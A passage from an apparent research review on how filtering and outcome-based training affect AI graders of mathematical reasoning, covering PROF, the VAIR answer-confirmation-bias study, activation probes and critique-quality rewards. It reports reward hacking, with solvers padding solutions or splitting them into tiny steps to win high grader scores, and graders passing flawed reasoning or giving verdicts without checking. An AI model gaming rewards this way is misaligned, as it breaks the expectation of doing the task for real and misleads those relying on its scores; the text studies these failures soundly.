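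Step-level voting still helped when the same model was used for judging and training. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in place of the 32B verifier, it raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1. A model can therefore improve as a grader by learning from its own most consistent judgments, at least over a single round.

Several different judges might catch more errors than one judge asked repeatedly. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a step only if several language models all agree on the location of the error. This rule doesn't favour right answers, but if one judge misses an error, the step is dropped even when the others caught it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that judges often share training data and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and that more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. By a standard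 statistical formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much evidence as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, so five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports training a solver on those of its own solutions whose final answers matched a target. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 5.5 points when the target was the known answer, by 4.5 when it was the consensus of other models, and by 1.5 when it was the solver's own most common answer. The paper attributes the smallest gain to systematic errors that the solver repeats and other models do not share. All three filters check only final answers, so they would keep a solution that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The results suggest that independent signals help in training a solver, but they do not show whether such signals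 improve the detection of bad steps.

### Filtering the solver's data instead

*Beyond Correctness* describes PROF (Process Consistency Filter), the method closest in form to a filter for agreement between a step-level grader and the outcome. But it has nearly the opposite effect on independent information, because the filtered data are used to train the solver rather than the grader. When the grader detects bad reasoning behind a right answer, the filter tends to remove that solution from the solver's training data. The solver then gets no reward for it, and the grader can still detect the same kind of error in the next batch.

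PROF works during reinforcement learning. For each problem, the solver writes n solutions, and the filter gives each one a consistency score,

c = [(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) / H − penalty] × O′,

where r₁ to r_H are the grader's scores for the H steps, and O′ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty applies to solutions with only one step or with too many. The filter ranks right and wrong answers separately and keeps similar numbers of each where possible. If 12 of 16 solutions are right and the developer wants to keep eight, it keeps the four right answers with the highest scores and all four wrong ones. When there are more wrong answers than it needs, one version of the method picks among them at random, and another keeps those whose steps the grader scored lowest.

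This filter ranks solutions, whereas the filters described so far require an exact match. It uses averages, so a single bad step in a long solution may hardly affect the ranking. In the sample in which Claude judged 26.28% of right answers to be flawed, discarding the lower half of the right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% for a random choice. About 35% of the discarded answers were therefore flawed, compared with 18% of those kept. The other two thirds or so of the discarded answers were sound in Claude's view. This waste is acceptable if the solver can write more solutions with little computation, although sampling and grading them adds to the cost of training.

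The main grader in these experiments was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues released. So a grader trained on consensus-filtered data was still useful for finding bad reasoning behind right answers.

For the 7-billion-parameter solver, average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks rose from 49.9% with outcome rewards alone to 51.7% with PROF. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on AMC 2023, a small set of competition problems, but fell by 3.1 on AIME 2024. Without AMC 2023, the average gain would be 0.6 points instead of 1.8. The version of PROF that picks wrong answers at random reached 50.6%, but it did better than the other version on two other solvers. It raised the average from 37.2% to 40.2% on a smaller Qwen solver and from 23.6% to 25.4% on a Llama solver.

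Adding the grader's scores directly to the reward worked worse than ignoring the grader, and the 7B solver's average fell to 47.3%. The solver learned to write long, repetitive solutions that earned high step scores. Under PROF, such padding can help a correct answer stay in the training data, but it does not increase the reward.

Final-answer accuracy doesn't show whether the reasoning improved, so in the PROF experiments Claude Sonnet 4.6 also checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the test problems. It found flawed reasoning in 8% of correct answers from the solver trained on outcomes alone and 6% of those from the solver trained with PROF. The difference is small, and the measure is approximate. Both rates are far below the 26.28% measured before training, although that figure comes from a different sample. If the two samples are comparable, ordinary outcome training accounted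 for most of the improvement.

Another comparison casts doubt on the idea that PROF's gains come mainly from catching bad reasoning. When Skywork-PRM-1.5B replaced the 7B grader, the solver's average accuracy went from 50.6% to 51.0% in one version and from 51.7% to 50.5% in the other. Yet Skywork-PRM-1.5B's average catch rate in Zhang and colleagues' test was 26.4%, about half that of the 7B grader. The filter does use some information from the scores, since choosing solutions at random was only slightly better than ordinary training. But that information may include clarity, length or the likelihood of success, as well as errors in the steps.

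Rahman and colleagues applied a related idea to single steps instead of whole solutions. Their reward normally reinforces every step of a solution with a good overall verdict and discourages every step of one with a bad verdict. In their selective advantage variant, a step affects training only if the grader's verdict on that step agrees with the overall verdict. Training therefore neither reinforces nor corrects a flawed step in a successful solution. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when all steps counted. The method needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one the solver split its work into so many small steps that the grader missed most of the errors.

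## Do graders favour right answers even without such a filter?

If a grader trained on filtered data misses errors in solutions with right answers, the filter may not be the cause, because the grader could have favoured right answers without it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in general-purpose reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they respond. Developers train these models mainly to reach right answers, not to grade other solutions. The paper calls the tendency answer confirmation bias, in which a model that can work out the right answer finds it in the solution and then treats the steps as sound.

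### Four kinds of planted flaw

Sun and colleagues built a dataset called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), which has 1,001 mathematical solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench. Each solution has one of four flaws, with 228 to 259 examples of each:

- **Missing premise:** the problem lacks a fact needed to solve it, and the solution uses the fact anyway.
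- **Shuffled reasoning:** the steps are in random order.
- **Missing reasoning:** the solution lacks an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution asserts the answer in academic language instead of deriving it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote these.

The researchers checked all the modified solutions by hand. They also assembled two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers, the other with faulty reasoning and wrong answers. A grader that used only the final answer would grade every control correctly but detect none of the planted flaws.

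Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six worked examples. Any grade below 3 for a flawed solution counted as a catch, even if the grader had deducted marks for something other than the flaw, so the catch rates may be slightly too high.

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound controls and marked down at least 97.4% of the wrong-answer controls. Catch rates were lower on the flawed solutions with right answers, at 25.2% for OpenAI's o1, 51.6% for GPT 5 and 83.4% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. The models did worse on problems from MATH than on the easier ones from GSM8K.

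For comparison, 195 American adults each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all based on GSM8K. They solved 80.8% of the problems, passed 83.1% of the sound solutions and marked down 80.3% of those with wrong answers. Their catch rate for flawed solutions with right answers was 74.5%, so a right answer affected their grading much less than it affected most of the models' grading.

A catch rate alone doesn't measure independent information, since a grader that marked down every solution would catch every flaw. The table shows estimates of the independent information for a set of right-answer solutions, half of them flawed. Each model's estimate is a range because the models marked down between 3.4% and 9.5% of the sound controls.

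| Grader | Catch rate | Sound solutions marked down | Independent information (maximum 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% | 3.4–9.5% | 0.03–0.08 |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% | 3.4–9.5% | 0.16–0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 3.4–9.5% | 0.45–0.56 |
| Human participants | 74.5% | 16.9% | 0.26 |

On these solutions, o1 did little more than predict whether the final answer was right. Claude Fable 5 provided about twice as much information as the human participants, even though the humans had easier problems.

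The gap between the flawed solutions and the wrong-answer controls overstates the effect of the final answer, because the two sets contain different kinds of errors. The controls have arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas and misread problems, which may be easier to notice than a missing step. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote all the controls, so its style might have helped graders identify them. To test this, Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 240 new controls in the style of the original solutions. Four of the five models tested still marked down at least 93.75% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 marked down 88.75%, compared with 97.4% of the earlier controls, so style had probably helped that model.

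With more ordinary errors, the gap may be much smaller, as Imran and Bulathwela's results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest.

### What the graders wrote

Sun and colleagues then looked for the cause in the graders' written reasoning. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 to classify whether each grader solved the problem independently or traced the solution step by step. They also used it to record whether the grader missed the flaw, noticed something odd but invented a justification for it, or rejected the flawed step.

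When grading solutions with planted flaws, models often solved the problem themselves and then missed the flaw or invented a justification for it. When the answer was wrong, they still often solved the problem first, but they rarely invented justifications.

In one example, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks, describing its claims as equivalent to t + 2t = 60, an equation that does not appear in the solution. Haiku classified this grading as step-by-step tracing, so a grader can excuse a flaw without first solving the problem separately.

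These classifications are rough. On 100 examples, Haiku agreed with human annotators on the method in 73% of cases and on the treatment of the flaw in 75%. It had only summaries of closed models' reasoning. Its instructions also defined independent solving as working out the answer and then glossing over the student's steps. Because glossing over steps is part of the definition, the link between solving first and missing flaws is partly built into the labels.

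### What the activations contain

Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Because this requires access to the model's weights, they used four open models: GPT-oss-20B and three versions of Qwen3. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to predict whether a solution's reasoning was sound.

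Sun and colleagues first trained their probe only on solutions that the model had graded correctly (sound ones it had passed and flawed ones it had failed). The probe for GPT-oss-20B was right about 89% of the time on new solutions of these two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had passed. They conclude that a valid answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

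But this training set had also passed an agreement filter, which kept only solutions where the model's verdict matched the true soundness of the reasoning. The probe could therefore have learned to predict the verdict instead of soundness. Such a probe would also score well on solutions the model graded correctly and fail on the flawed ones that the model passed.

The same ambiguity affects a second experiment, which applied probes at ten points during the grader's reasoning. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B eventually passed, the probes' estimate of the probability that the solution's reasoning was sound rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8. The right answer may have gradually overridden the model's uncertainty, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but the estimate would also rise if the probes were tracking the verdict the model was about to give.

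Training a probe on all the solutions, including the flawed ones that the model had passed, avoids this problem. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe's average accuracy on those missed flaws was still near chance, but results varied widely between flaws. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions identified by each model's verdict and by its probe.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: verdict | GPT-oss-20B: probe | Qwen3-4B: verdict | Qwen3-4B: probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict | Qwen3-235B: probe |
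|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 | 84.0 | 17.2 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 | 56.9 | 13.7 | 65.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

For shuffled reasoning, the probes did far better than the verdicts. Sun and colleagues infer that the models detect the flaw internally but pass the solution anyway. But the probes may show only that the activations record the order of the steps. A model can register that steps are out of order without treating this as an error, as GPT-5.4 did in one written judgment, where it described the steps as "somewhat scrambled" but found "no real logical flaw".

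For missing premises, the probes did hardly better than the verdicts, which suggests that the models often failed to notice the gap at all.

### Changing only the answer

To test whether the answer affects the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the open models had judged correct and added 1 to each final answer, leaving the steps unchanged. They recorded each model's activations at the altered answer, then substituted them for the original ones while the model graded the original solution. The model therefore read the original text, but with activations from a wrong answer. The table shows how often this changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect". In the single-layer version, they replaced activations only in the layer where the probe had been most accurate.

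| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Replacing the activations in all layers changed more than half of the verdicts in every model, which is good evidence that the answer helps determine the verdict. It also shows that these models are not pure outcome predictors, which would have failed every solution once its answer was wrong. GPT-oss-20B still passed about 30% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the written answer were wrong.

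The experiment provides weaker evidence that the right answer had kept graders from noticing the planted flaw, because changing the answer adds a second error, and a grader can reject the altered solution for that error alone. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B passed an empty, circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After the answer was changed, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and its quoted reasoning did not mention the circularity.

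Sun and colleagues also found that replacing the activations changed verdicts at similar rates for all four flaws. They take this as evidence that the right answer is necessary for the failure whatever the flaw. But we would also expect similar rates if the graders were simply noticing a wrong answer, since that error is the same in every case. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how often the new rejections identified the planted flaw. Sun and colleagues report that after the replacement, graders invented justifications less often and rejected a flaw more often. But they count the rejection for a wrong coefficient as a success, so those totals don't settle the question.

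### Flaws and grading standards

Some of the low catch rates may reflect a disagreement about what deserves full marks. In one problem, a 60-mile bike trip has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. One solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, so the stops are 25 miles apart, but omits the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks, reasoning that the student must have done the subtraction "internally", and some teachers would do the same. Human participants given the same kind of grading task were close to chance on missing steps.

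The instructions were clearer about some errors than others. The rubric for the nine main models listed "logical leaps" as a serious error, but none of the six worked examples gave a low grade because of a missing step. One example did give a shuffled solution 1 out of 3, so a model that gave such a solution full marks went against an explicit standard. The open models in the activation experiments had a shorter prompt, which told them to fail any solution with logical gaps, even if its answer was right, but did not mention the order of the steps. That could explain many of their misses on shuffled solutions, but it does little to explain Qwen3-4B's catch rate of 13.7% on missing steps.

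Missing premises are a clearer case, because a solution that invents a fact is unsound by almost any standard. They also complicate the explanation based on answer confirmation, because a grader cannot solve a problem that lacks a necessary fact. It can confirm the answer only if it accepts the invented fact or has memorised the original problem.

A separate test suggests that graders can detect bad reasoning when the final answers don't help them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked models to choose the better of two responses to 500 questions. Both responses had the right answer, but GPT-4-Turbo had replaced the reasoning in the better one with nonsense, so a good judge should switch to the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched in 62% of cases and GPT-4o in 97%. Five judges from 2026 ranged from 89% to 97%. Jev, a model that returns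 a probability for each option without writing an explanation, reached 98%.

Because the two answers match, a bias towards right answers would not lead a judge to prefer either response. The test is therefore a poor measure of answer confirmation bias but a useful check on whether judges read the reasoning. It is also very easy. In one rewritten solution, the price of a pen depends on unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. The results are consistent with those for VAIR's circular solutions, most of which the models also caught.

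### Is training on outcomes the cause?

Sun and colleagues suspect that reasoning models favour right answers because developers reward them for reaching right answers and not for checking steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also points out that such training does not explicitly supervise the quality of reasoning. It adds that grading may also be poor because checking every step usually takes more ability than judging a final answer.

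The VAIR experiments cannot separate these explanations, because they compare finished models and do not vary the training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this. The human results do not settle the question either, because people differ from language models in much more than their incentives.

Similar biases appear in tasks without a mathematical answer to confirm. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B could judge an argument's logic separately from the plausibility of its content. The models' activations represented the two properties very similarly. Adding the plausibility representation while a model judged validity changed its judgments, and adding the validity representation changed its judgments of plausibility. Favouring right answers may therefore be one case of a broader tendency to confuse a believable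 conclusion with a good argument. If so, removing outcome rewards might not remove the bias.

This tendency varies between models, however. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the others, especially on missing premises and shuffled steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to make models better at evaluating reasoning, though any such changes are not public. The results do show that a model can be very good at solving problems and also be a better grader than o1.

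### How step-level graders could inherit the bias

Sun and colleagues report that step-level graders fail on VAIR in similar ways, even though developers train them specifically to check reasoning. This is surprising because many of them score each step before reaching the final answer.

The paper conjectures that these graders pick up the bias from their training labels. In the bike example, a strong model continuing from "40 miles remain" can easily supply the missing subtraction and reach 25, so a rollout label marks the incomplete reasoning as correct. A strong model can also often recover from steps in the wrong order. A model that is better at solving problems can repair more gaps, so its labels will record fewer of them.

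This mechanism is plausible, and the very low catch rates of graders trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels are consistent with it. But Sun and colleagues did not test it by training graders on different labels. It also applies better to missing and shuffled steps than to an invented premise, which a continuation may accept.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* identifies an excess of correct step labels as a cause of lenient grading. Even a failed solution usually has several sound steps before its first error, so this excess arises without a filter and does not depend on final answers. It should raise the scores of bad steps whether or not the final answer is right. If a grader misses the same type of error more often when the answer is right, the excess cannot be the whole explanation.

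### Filtering the verdicts of a biased grader

Unfiltered models can already favour right answers, so a low catch rate after filtering does not by itself show that the filter caused a loss. The catch rate would have to be lower than that of the same model trained on unfiltered verdicts. The Qwen graders catch many such errors even after one kind of filtering, but they were not compared with versions trained on unfiltered verdicts.

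A filter for agreement with the final answer would still preserve the bias in the training labels. Among flawed solutions with right answers, it would remove every grade that correctly flags the flaw and keep every grade that misses it.

| Model that supplies the verdicts | Correct flags before filtering | Correct flags after filtering | Flawed solutions labelled sound, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
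| o1 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| GPT 5 | 52 | 0 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83 | 0 | 17 |

With o1 as the original grader, the filter removes fairly little, because most of the verdicts were already wrong. With Claude Fable 5, the unfiltered verdicts contain about five correct flags for every miss, enough to teach a new grader that right answers can come from bad reasoning. The filter therefore discards the most evidence of such reasoning when the original grader is good at finding it.

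Keeping only the labels on which a language-model judge and rollouts agree may not correct the bias either. The judge may accept a solution with a missing step when the answer is right, and a strong model can fill the same gap in its rollouts, so both can miss it.

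## Can a written judgment be right for the wrong reason?

Generative graders write a critique before their verdict, which should make it easier to tell whether they checked the work or only recognised a right answer. But many developers still reward or keep critiques based only on the verdict. A critique with bad reasoning can therefore be accepted because its verdict is right, just as a solution with bad reasoning can pass a final-answer check.

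Suppose a solver expands 2(x + 3) = 14 as 2x + 3 = 14, correctly subtracts 3 to get 2x = 11, and answers x = 5.5. One critique identifies the bad expansion and ends with "incorrect". Another accepts the expansion, objects that 14 − 3 is not 11, and also ends with "incorrect". A filter that checks each verdict against the correctness of the final answer keeps both critiques, so the next grader learns from a false objection as well as a true one.

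Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, express the problem as an equation. If v is the grader's verdict and v* the right one, the expected reward for right verdicts is

E[1(v = v*)] = Pr(v = v* | input).

The critique does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so two graders that are right 80% of the time receive the same reward, even if one always gives sound reasons and the other never does. The equation does not imply that training makes the reasons worse, because a grader that checks carefully may also be right more often.

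### Critiques that pass a verdict filter

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked the content of critiques that had passed such a filter. They gave a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mathematical problem, a solver's solution and a reference solution. The model wrote a step-by-step critique and ended by judging the solver's final answer "True" or "False". The researchers kept a critique only if this verdict was correct.

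They then read 30 kept critiques from each of two datasets and found 24 accurate in one and 23 in the other. So 13 of the 60 critiques (22%) had faulty content, although every verdict was right and the model had seen a reference solution. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 13% to 34%.

A critique can flag a bad step, still end with "True" and pass the filter, as with Fan and colleagues' separate verdicts on steps and outcome. Yang and colleagues did not report how often the kept critiques flagged errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

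A verifier trained only on the kept critiques was little better than a majority vote at choosing among 16 solutions. With the smaller of two solvers, it reached 55.5% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the vote. Reinforcement learning on verdicts then raised its accuracy to 58.2%, so Yang and colleagues built a useful verifier despite the flawed critiques. But this test measures only final-answer accuracy, so it does not show whether the critiques became more accurate. In an earlier run, about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to answer "False" almost every time. Balancing right and wrong solutions fixed this.

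### Flawed critiques behind right preferences

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in pairwise preference tasks, where a grader reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the better one. In January 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a right choice came with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts recorded their preferences and reasons. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each grader's critique with the human one, and counted the grader's critique as flawed if the two had too little in common.

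The last column below is calculated from the others, on the assumption that every wrong choice came with a flawed critique. The researchers found this to be nearly always true.

| Grader | Right choices | Flawed critiques among right choices | Right choices among flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 58% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65.0% | 44.2% | 45% |

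Flawed critiques led to the right choice about half the time, about as often as random guessing would. The paper's introduction gives the share of flawed critiques as 20–30%, but the share is higher for two of these three graders.

Comparing a grader's critique with a human's is an imperfect test, because the grader can make a valid point that the human left out. To check the test, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared each critique's main points with those in the human critique, but with only 36 when it judged the critique without seeing the human one. The cheaper GPT-5 mini agreed with 42 labels when it saw the human critiques and 24 when it didn't. Both models therefore needed the human reasons to do this job well.

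Wang, Wang and colleagues then trained graders with a reward for critique quality. A wrong choice gets 0, a right choice with a flawed critique gets 1, and a right choice with a critique close enough to the human one gets 1 + λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. A right choice with a flawed critique still gets most of the reward, but training compares each attempt with the average for several attempts at the same example. If λ is 0.5 and three of four attempts get 1.5 while the fourth has a flawed critique and gets 1, the average is 1.375, so training makes the fourth attempt less likely.

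The paper reports that this raised a 7-billion-parameter grader's average accuracy on seven preference benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. However, the seven scores it lists for the new grader average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The grader improved on all seven benchmarks.

The difference was much larger when the graders chose between computer programs. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, the solver alone passed 77.1% of problems. Its pass rate rose to 86.0% when the grader trained with critique rewards picked the best of eight attempts, but fell to 75.0% with the grader trained only on choices. Two graders with similar accuracy on preference benchmarks can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

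### Matching reasons one by one

A month later, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a finer measure called rationale consistency. They split the human explanations for 1,000 HelpSteer3 examples into three to seven separate reasons each. The grader lists its five most important reasons, and a language model matches them with the human ones. Each reason can be used only once, and each match gets a score from 0 to 1. The grader's score for an example is the sum of the match scores divided by the number of human reasons.

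In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human experts preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that response A exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 counted the characters, identified the missing name, and matched three of the four reasons, for a score of 0.75. o3-mini cited B's emoji and clear labels as strengths and scored 0.

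The researchers tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency, which measures how many of the human reasons a model recovers. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 in its choices, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. A model can lose points by giving other valid reasons, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of its reasons are false. The average also includes examples where the model made the wrong choice, so it does not measure how often a model makes the right choice for the wrong reason.

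For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the right choice by a reward for matching human reasons. A right choice with no matching reasons therefore earns 0, whereas in the January study it earned 1. The table compares this method with training on choices alone.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
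| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The large gain on HelpSteer3 comes partly from training on the same dataset with a closely related measure. The creative-writing examples came from different annotators and are a better test. On those examples, rewarding reasons raised the untrained model's score by only 0.014, while training on choices alone lowered it by 0.071. So the evidence that choice-only training damages a grader's reasons is stronger than the evidence that rewarding reasons teaches skills that carry over to new kinds of text.

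During training, both graders received almost the same reward for their choices, so a developer who watched only that reward would have missed the decline. On harder tests, the grader trained on choices alone did make worse choices. On JudgeBench, which tests difficult knowledge and reasoning, a 30-billion-parameter grader scored 75.7% after training on choices alone and 82.0% after training on both choices and reasons. Training on reasons alone also failed, because the grader made choices that contradicted its own reasons.

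In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the harm from training on choices alone depends on the model. They measured how often a model chose correctly but gave reasons that missed the key points of a reference explanation. After this training, the rate rose for Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks, including from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3, even though its choices became slightly more accurate. The rate hardly changed for the smaller Qwen3-8B, going from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3. When training also rewarded agreement with the reference explanations, the rates fell to 29.2% for the larger model and 34.6% for the smaller one.

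Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the graders' reasons agreed with them. Its own rate of mismatched reasons was the lowest of the models tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, which may partly reflect agreement with itself. Some of the improvement from training on its explanations could likewise be imitation of Gemini. This problem matters less for the decline in Qwen3-14B, since that model trained only on choices.

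Agreement with a reference also differs from soundness. Sun, Bai and colleagues point out that a critique can be valid without resembling the reference, or can resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. Both February papers measure agreement and treat it as evidence of soundness. That inference is reasonable when a grader praises emoji and misses a broken length limit, but less so when experts could defend several different reasons.

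### Lucky rejections by a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examines judgments of correctness rather than preference. A strong model wrote programs, and a weaker model judged whether each was correct. In some formats, the judge also read a critic's objections or endorsement. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. Another model, Claude Opus, then reviewed samples of the judges' written reasoning.

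Opus called 30–75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, meaning that the judge rejected a faulty program without doing the work that would justify the rejection. The exact range is unreliable because the samples had only about 20 correct rejections per format and no human checked the labels. But the contrast with a stronger judge is too large to dismiss for those reasons. Opus found that Qwen3.5-35B had checked the program itself in 94–99% of its correct verdicts, compared with 25–67% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B checked least often when it had a critic's opinion to repeat.

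A lucky rejection in this sense is unsupported but not necessarily random. The study's error rates for the full debate format imply that about 35% of the programs were faulty and that about 73% of Qwen3-4B's rejections were correct. Random rejections would have been correct only about 35% of the time, so the judge was evidently using some real signal, such as the critic's opinion, without verifying it. A verdict filter would keep these lucky rejections, and a model retrained on them, including the judge itself, could learn to give verdicts without checking.

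### Would it help to make graders locate the error?

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that judgments in preference tasks are often right by luck because there are only two choices. If a step-level grader must name the one wrong step among ten, a random guess is right 10% of the time, compared with 50% for a two-way verdict.

Suppose a filter receives 100 critiques, of which 60 are sound and always give the right result, and the other 40 are guesses.

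| What the filter checks | Chance that a guess passes | Guesses kept | Guesses as a share of kept critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-way verdict | 1 in 2 | 20 | 25% (20 of 80) |
| The location of one error among ten steps | 1 in 10 | 4 | 6% (4 of 64) |

Checking locations would remove most of the lucky critiques. This fits the result of Khalifa and colleagues, whose grader did better when its training data were filtered by human step labels than when they were filtered by outcome.

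The 10% figure is optimistic, though, because errors are not spread evenly across steps. If 30% of first errors fall on the same step, a grader that always names that step will be right 30% of the time, and guesses will make up 17% of the kept critiques. A grader can also name the right step and give a false reason. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

The effect of the reward depends on more than the number of possible labels. Fan and colleagues also rewarded a two-way verdict, but their grader became much better at locating errors, probably because checking the steps helped it predict the outcome. In preference tasks, length, formatting and tone can predict the human choice fairly well, so a grader can stop checking and still be rewarded.

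The larger problem is that a filter for agreement with the final answer never checks where a grader locates the errors. When a solution has a right answer but a wrong step, a grader that never looks for errors always passes the filter.

Elasky and colleagues saw a similar case in pilot debates about mathematics. One solution to an inequality problem depended on the claim that a linear sequence gives the maximum. The critic accepted this claim without proof and endorsed the solution. The final answer was right, so a check of the answer would have counted the endorsement as correct.

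## Does the loss grow over repeated rounds of retraining?

Developers often retrain a model several times, using each version to produce the data for the next. If an agreement filter removes the grader's correct flags on right-answer solutions in every round, the catch rate could keep falling. It could also level off or rise if the grader gains more from the cleaner labels on wrong-answer solutions than it loses from the removed flags.

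### Keeping the reasoning when the answer is right

Training a model on its own reasoning when the answer is right goes back to the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. In each round, the model wrote reasoning and an answer for many questions, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. If the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the original GPT-J on everything they had kept and used the result to start the next round. Earlier rounds therefore influenced later ones only through the data.

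On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, this raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for a GPT-J trained to give answers without reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% when trained on answers alone.

STaR doesn't check the reasoning. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time, and simple cues such as similar wording raise that to about 30%, so some of the reasoning it keeps must have reached the right answer by luck. In one example, about where a person can gain knowledge other than from school or text, the model's output restated the question and then gave the correct option, "meeting", without justification. In another, about a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the reasoning was that people wait for flights at airports, but the output ended, "Therefore, the answer is train station", which was the correct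 option. The model had been trained on examples that included the right answer as a hint, and had learned from them that the final answer always matched the hint, whatever the reasoning was.

Right answers reached by wrong reasoning harmed the model when the training data contained enough of them. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more data by making the model's sampling more random, which produced more of these examples, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In arithmetic, where the model wrote out each column of a sum, its working gradually became nonsense and it stopped improving.

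With the normal settings, however, the reasoning seems to have improved. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to prefer the later explanation. Repeated filtering by final answers can therefore improve reasoning on average, even though it lets some bad reasoning through. A grader's overall verdict on a solution is a yes-or-no decision, and Zelikman and colleagues expected more trouble with such decisions, where guesses are right half the time. They left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning in these cases.

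V-STaR, one of STaR's successors, trains a grader as well as a solver. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, it pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones and trains the grader to prefer the correct ones. It thus uses the failed solutions that STaR discards. But if "correct" means only that the final answer is right, the preferred solutions will include some that reached the answer by luck, and the grader will learn to favour those too.

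### How a model reinforces its own mistakes

In pseudo-labelling, an image classifier trained on a few labelled images predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, then trains on its predictions. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how training on wrong predictions makes the model more confident in them and more resistant to change, an effect they call confirmation bias. This differs from the answer confirmation bias that Sun and colleagues studied, in which a right answer leads a grader to accept bad steps.

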